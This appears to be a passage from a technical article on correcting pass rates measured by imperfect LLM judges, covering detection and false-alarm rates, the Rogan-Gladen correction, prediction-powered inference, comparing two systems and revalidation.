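| 5% | 8.75% | 46% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 5.75% | 14% | 0.2% |

The last column falls only because failures become rarer. The evaluator misses one in five of them in every row.

The rejection rate matches the failure rate only in the 20% row, where missed failures and false alarms cancel. In general, they cancel when the failure rate *x* equals *f*/(*f* + 1 − *q*), as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows in terms of accuracy. The pass rate is too low when the failure rate is below that point and too high when it is above. For a lenient evaluator that catches 25% of failures and rejects 1% of acceptable outputs, the point is 1.3%, so its pass rate is too high for any system that fails more often than that.

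A test set of difficult cases can also give a misleading estimate of precision. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer that flags unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. For responses to one type of prompt, the scorer's precision was 63% in a sample chosen to contain difficult cases and 97% in a balanced sample. The difficult sample was useful for finding the scorer's mistakes, but not for predicting how often its flags would be right.

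### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows *q* and *f*, it can work back from the rejection rate *y* to the failure rate. Since *y* = *qx* + *f*(1 − *x*), solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*y* − *f*) / (*q* − *f*).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the evaluator above, it gives (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05) = 0.05, the true failure rate.

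The correction works only if both error rates are accurate for the system's own outputs. If the evaluator wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs and catches 80% of constructed failures but only 50% of natural ones, it will reject 7.25% of the outputs of a system that fails 5% of the time. A team that uses the 80% will calculate (0.0725 − 0.05)/0.75 and report a failure rate of 3%. Scoring more outputs would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. With these rates, the estimate is always 60% of the true value, so a system that fails 20% of the time would seem to fail 12% of the time.

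Errors in the false-alarm rate, *f*, distort the estimated failure rate more when failures are rare. If the evaluator really rejects 7% of acceptable outputs, not 5%, the same 5% failure rate is estimated as 7.5%. That two-point error in *f* distorts the estimate more than a 30-point error in *q* would. For small errors, one point in *f* shifts the estimate (1 − *x*)/*x* times as much as one point in *q*, or 19 times as much at a failure rate of 5%. Fortunately, *f* is also easier to measure than *q*.

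When the labelled sample contains very few failures, it is more honest to give a range of answers than a single one. The next table shows what a rejection rate of 8.75% implies if the false-alarm rate is known to be 5%.

| Failure detection rate | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.9% |
| 80% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 29% | 15.6% |

An evaluator that has caught three out of three failures could have a detection rate anywhere from 29%, the exact lower limit, to 100%. The data are therefore consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 4% to 16%, and uncertainty about false alarms would widen that range.

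### How much uncertainty the correction adds

With more labelled failures, a standard formula combines the sources of uncertainty. The variance of the corrected failure rate is approximately

[*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + *x*²*q*(1 − *q*)/*m*<sub>F</sub> + (1 − *x*)²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*<sub>A</sub>] / (*q* − *f*)²,

where *n* is the number of outputs with only the evaluator's verdict, *m*<sub>F</sub> the number of labelled failures and *m*<sub>A</sub> the number of labelled acceptable outputs. The three terms cover the rejection rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Dividing by (*q* − *f*)², the square of Youden's J, makes all of them larger when the evaluator discriminates poorly.

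Suppose the evaluator judges 10,000 outputs and rejects 8.75% of them. Experts label another 400 randomly chosen outputs and find 20 failures. The evaluator catches 16 of those 20 and wrongly rejects 19 of the 380 acceptable outputs. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.1 percentage points either way. Uncertainty about the false-alarm rate accounts for 80% of the variance, and uncertainty about the detection rate accounts for 14%, so judging a million outputs instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval.

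The experts' 400 labels alone give a failure rate of 5%, with an interval of only 2.1 percentage points either way. In this example, the team would get a better estimate by ignoring the evaluator's 10,000 verdicts.

The formula also fails when the evaluator catches every labelled failure, because the second term is then zero. The interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* avoids this by adding one imaginary catch and one imaginary miss. Three catches out of three become four out of five, which keeps some uncertainty in the result. But the two imaginary cases then make up much of the evidence.

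### Testing the system against a limit

Sometimes a team only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a limit *t*, for example 10%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a hypothesis test for this. The test assumes that the system's failure rate is at least *t*, and certifies the system only if the evaluator's rejection rate is too low to fit that assumption.

1. Experts label a small random sample, and the team estimates *q* and *f* from it.
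2. The team calculates the rejection rate expected at the limit, *f* + (*q* − *f*)*t*. In the worked example this is 12.5%.
3. It subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in the rejection rate, *q* and *f*. For a 5% risk of certifying a system that is exactly at the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or 2.3 points here.
4. The system passes if the evaluator rejects less than the result, 10.2%. The observed 8.75% is low enough.

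The noisy test assumes that the evaluator's error rates are the same in both samples. Feng and colleagues also work out when this test is more likely to certify a good system than a test on the expert labels alone. The evaluator in the example doesn't meet their condition. If the true failure rate is 5%, the noisy test would certify the system about 86% of the time, compared with about 99% for a test on the 400 expert labels alone. An evaluator with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would meet the condition.

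*Noisy but Valid* describes a finite-sample guarantee against false certification, but the proven bound is the chosen 5% plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of labelled failures. With three failures, this term could be large. As described above, the margin also includes no allowance for uncertainty in the detection rate when the evaluator has caught every labelled failure. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare, and suggest exact bounds as a future improvement. Their main simulation used a failure-rate limit of 25%, far above the failure rates of systems whose outputs experts almost always accept.

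### Putting bounds on the evaluator's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* uses maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate *x* and the evaluator's two error rates, *q* and *f*, together. This means choosing the values that make all the observed counts most probable, including the two-by-two table from the labelled sample and the number of rejections in the larger one. The method also keeps *q* and *f* within set bounds, which prevents a small labelled sample from producing implausible error rates.

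The bounds are 75% credible intervals calculated from the same expert labels, assuming that every detection rate was equally likely before labelling. In tests on real data, the constraint reduced the squared error of the estimated failure rate by up to about 9%. A version that groups outputs by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

When the sample contains few failures, the bounds depend more on the starting assumption than on the data. For an evaluator that has caught three out of three failures, the interval with equal tails is 59% to 97%, which excludes a catch rate of 50%. If the sample contains no failures, the bounds are 12.5% and 87.5% however good the evaluator is. A team could instead take the bounds from a large set of constructed failures, but those bounds might be narrow and wrong, and more data wouldn't remove the bias.

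In one of the paper's simulations, the system failed 1% of the time and an excellent judge caught 99% of failures and wrongly flagged 1% of passes. With 100 expert labels and 10,000 further verdicts, the estimated failure rate had a root-mean-square error of 7.7 percentage points. Counting failures in the 100 expert labels alone would have given an error of about one point. When the system failed 2% of the time, the error with the same judge and number of labels was 1.2 points. A few very wrong estimates must account for most of the 7.7-point error, because the average estimate at the 1% failure rate was only 1.8%. A team with one labelled sample cannot tell whether its own estimate is one of the very wrong ones.

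### Keeping expert labels in the estimate

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' own failure rate and uses the evaluator only to adjust it. The estimate is

experts' failure rate + λ × (evaluator's rejection rate on the large sample − its rejection rate on the labelled sample).

If experts find 5% failures in 400 outputs, and the evaluator rejects 8.75% of those 400 but 10% of the large sample, the labelled outputs were probably a little better than usual. Adding the 1.25-point difference between the evaluator's two rejection rates, multiplied by a weight λ of 0.43, raises the estimated failure rate from 5% to about 5.5%. The original method always uses a weight of 1, while the later PPI++ version uses the weight that minimises the estimate's variance.

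This method doesn't require the evaluator's error rates. A poor evaluator makes the adjustment less useful but doesn't bias it, provided that the labelled outputs are a random sample from the same system. The method therefore doesn't depend on whether results on constructed failures transfer to natural ones. However, it can't use constructed failures, because they aren't a sample of what the system produces. The Rogan–Gladen correction can use them, but only by assuming that the evaluator detects them at the same rate as natural failures.

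The next table gives approximate 95% margins for the same evaluator, with 400 expert labels and 10,000 further verdicts.

| Method | Failure rate 5% | Failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±2.1 points | ±4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±2.4 points | ±3.5 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.8 points | ±3.3 points |

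All three methods improve on the expert labels when half the outputs are failures. When 5% are failures, only PPI++ does, and the gain is small. At that rate, the evaluator flags more good outputs than failures, so its verdicts predict the experts' labels less well. The squared correlation between the verdicts and the labels falls from 0.58 at a 50% failure rate to 0.33 at 5% and 0.10 at 1%.

PPI++ does not work if the labelled sample contains no failures. The calculated weight is then zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0% with a standard error of zero, however many outputs the evaluator has rejected. It is better to calculate an exact upper limit from the expert labels. For example, if experts find no failures in 400 random outputs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.75%, with 95% confidence.

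*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) uses the same idea to plan a study. Kim objects to the common practice of collecting expert labels to justify an LLM judge and then leaving them out of the main analysis. In Kim's design, the judge rates all *N* outputs and experts rate a random subset. A model uses the judge's ratings to predict the expert rating of every output, and the actual expert ratings then correct the average prediction. The corrections use the same inverse-probability weights as stratified sampling. Because the team sets each output's chance of expert review, the estimate remains valid even if the predictions are bad.

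The number of expert labels required is

*N* / [1 + (*N*/*n*\* − 1)/(1 − *R*²)],

where *n*\* is the number that would be enough without a judge and *R*² is the squared correlation between the predictions and the experts' ratings. In Kim's example, *R*² is 0.70 and a study without a judge would need 200 expert labels. With 2,000 judge ratings it needs only 65. Adding still more judge ratings could never bring this below 60, because the minimum is *n*\*(1 − *R*²).

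The evaluator saves far fewer expert labels when failures are rare. With 10,000 verdicts from the evaluator in the table, a team would need about 174 expert labels at a failure rate of 50%, 270 at 5% and 360 at 1% to do as well as with 400 expert labels alone. These figures also assume that the team turns the verdicts into good predictions of the expert labels. Using each verdict directly as the prediction is the same as a weight of 1, which was worse than using no evaluator in the 5% column.

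*R*² has to come from a pilot study, and a small pilot may give a very poor estimate. In a pilot of 60 outputs with three failures and three false alarms, *R*² would be 0.47 if the evaluator caught all three failures, 0.23 if it caught two and 0.06 if it caught one.

Kim also shows that experts should review more of the outputs where the judge predicts expert labels poorly. In an example with two groups of 500 outputs, where *R*² was 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second, the cheapest design used 33 expert labels in the first group and 61 in the second, while another design with the same precision used 195 in total. However, the cheapest design saved at most about 13% compared with reviewing the same share of every group, and barely 2% when the judge's quality differed less between the groups.

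### Comparing two systems

Teams often use pass rates to decide whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. If the evaluator's error rates differ between the versions, the worse version can have the higher pass rate.

For example, suppose the old version fails 5% of the time and the evaluator catches 80% of its failures. The new version fails 6% of the time, but its errors are subtler and the evaluator catches only half of them. If the evaluator also wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs from each version, it rejects 8.75% of the old version's outputs overall and 7.7% of the new version's. Correcting both figures with the evaluator's error rates on the old version gives estimated failure rates of 5% and 3.6%. The new version fails more often, but the raw figures make it look better, and the correction widens its apparent lead.

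According to Crayton's formula, the evaluator overstates a system's failure rate by *f*(1 − *x*) − (1 − *q*)*x*, which is its false alarms minus its missed failures, as shares of all outputs. The error in the measured difference between two systems is the difference between their overstatements. This error can be present even when the evaluator is highly accurate on the pooled outputs, because its mistakes may fall mostly on one system's outputs.

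Crayton's experiment compared prompts rather than systems, but the same arithmetic applies. Six models answered questions about things that don't exist and then received various follow-up messages. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the automatic scorer had an F1 of 0.92. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 3% to 33% across the six types of prompt, though with 48 responses per type, chance could explain the variation.

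Stronger evidence came from 300 matched cases, each comparing the same model on the same question under different follow-ups. According to the scorer, a follow-up expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points compared with a neutral request to reconsider. A separate LLM rater, which supplied the reference labels, put the increase at 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. The scorer's estimate was 7.0 points higher (95% interval 1.3 to 12.8). The experiment shows that the choice of scorer can create an apparent effect, but it doesn't establish that the smaller figure is right, because no human checked the reference labels.

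Crayton also applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to another pair of prompts, using separate error rates for each prompt. The correction reduced the difference between the prompts from 11.3 points to 3.2, while the reference rater found a difference of 7.0. The interval around the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to 19.7, too wide to show which prompt produced more unsupported claims.

Error rates also differ between the systems being judged. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* had Gemma 4 31B judge answers from two smaller models. The judge's Youden's J was similar for both on mathematics questions (0.64 and 0.67), but on biology questions it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with shared error rates gave a confident result in the wrong direction. This correction was also less accurate than the raw verdicts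 in some of the paper's simulations.

The paper recommends estimating J separately for each system and checking whether the difference could be zero. With few failures, the intervals are so wide that a difference of zero will nearly always be plausible, but this isn't evidence that the error rates are equal. It is safer to have experts label outputs from both systems, preferably on the same inputs, and use prediction-powered inference with each system's own labels. This loses much of the labeling effort saved by reusing an earlier validation, but it works even if the evaluator's error rates differ between the systems.

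### When to validate again

Crayton recommends treating a validation as a record of specific conditions and starting a new one when any of them changes. The conditions include the scorer, its prompt, the definition of a failure, the models under test, the mix of cases and the process that produces the reference labels. For most teams, this means validating again after changing the evaluator, after updating the system being evaluated, and when users start asking for different things.

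If only the evaluator has changed, the team can recheck it by rerunning it on outputs that experts have already labelled. If the system or its inputs have changed, those outputs no longer represent the ones the evaluator receives, so experts have to label new ones.

A sudden change in the pass rate is a good reason to check, but it doesn't identify the cause. A rise in the rejection rate from 8.75% to 10.65% could mean that the system's failure rate has risen from 5% to 7.5%, or that the evaluator's false-alarm rate has risen from 5% to 7%. A steady pass rate can also be misleading. If an update raises the failure rate from 5% to 8.3% and makes the failures subtler, so that the evaluator catches 50% of them instead of 80%, the rejection rate stays at 8.75% while the number of missed failures in every 10,000 outputs rises from 100 to about 417. Experts therefore need to keep labelling a small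 random sample of outputs, including ones the evaluator accepts, even when the pass rate looks stable.
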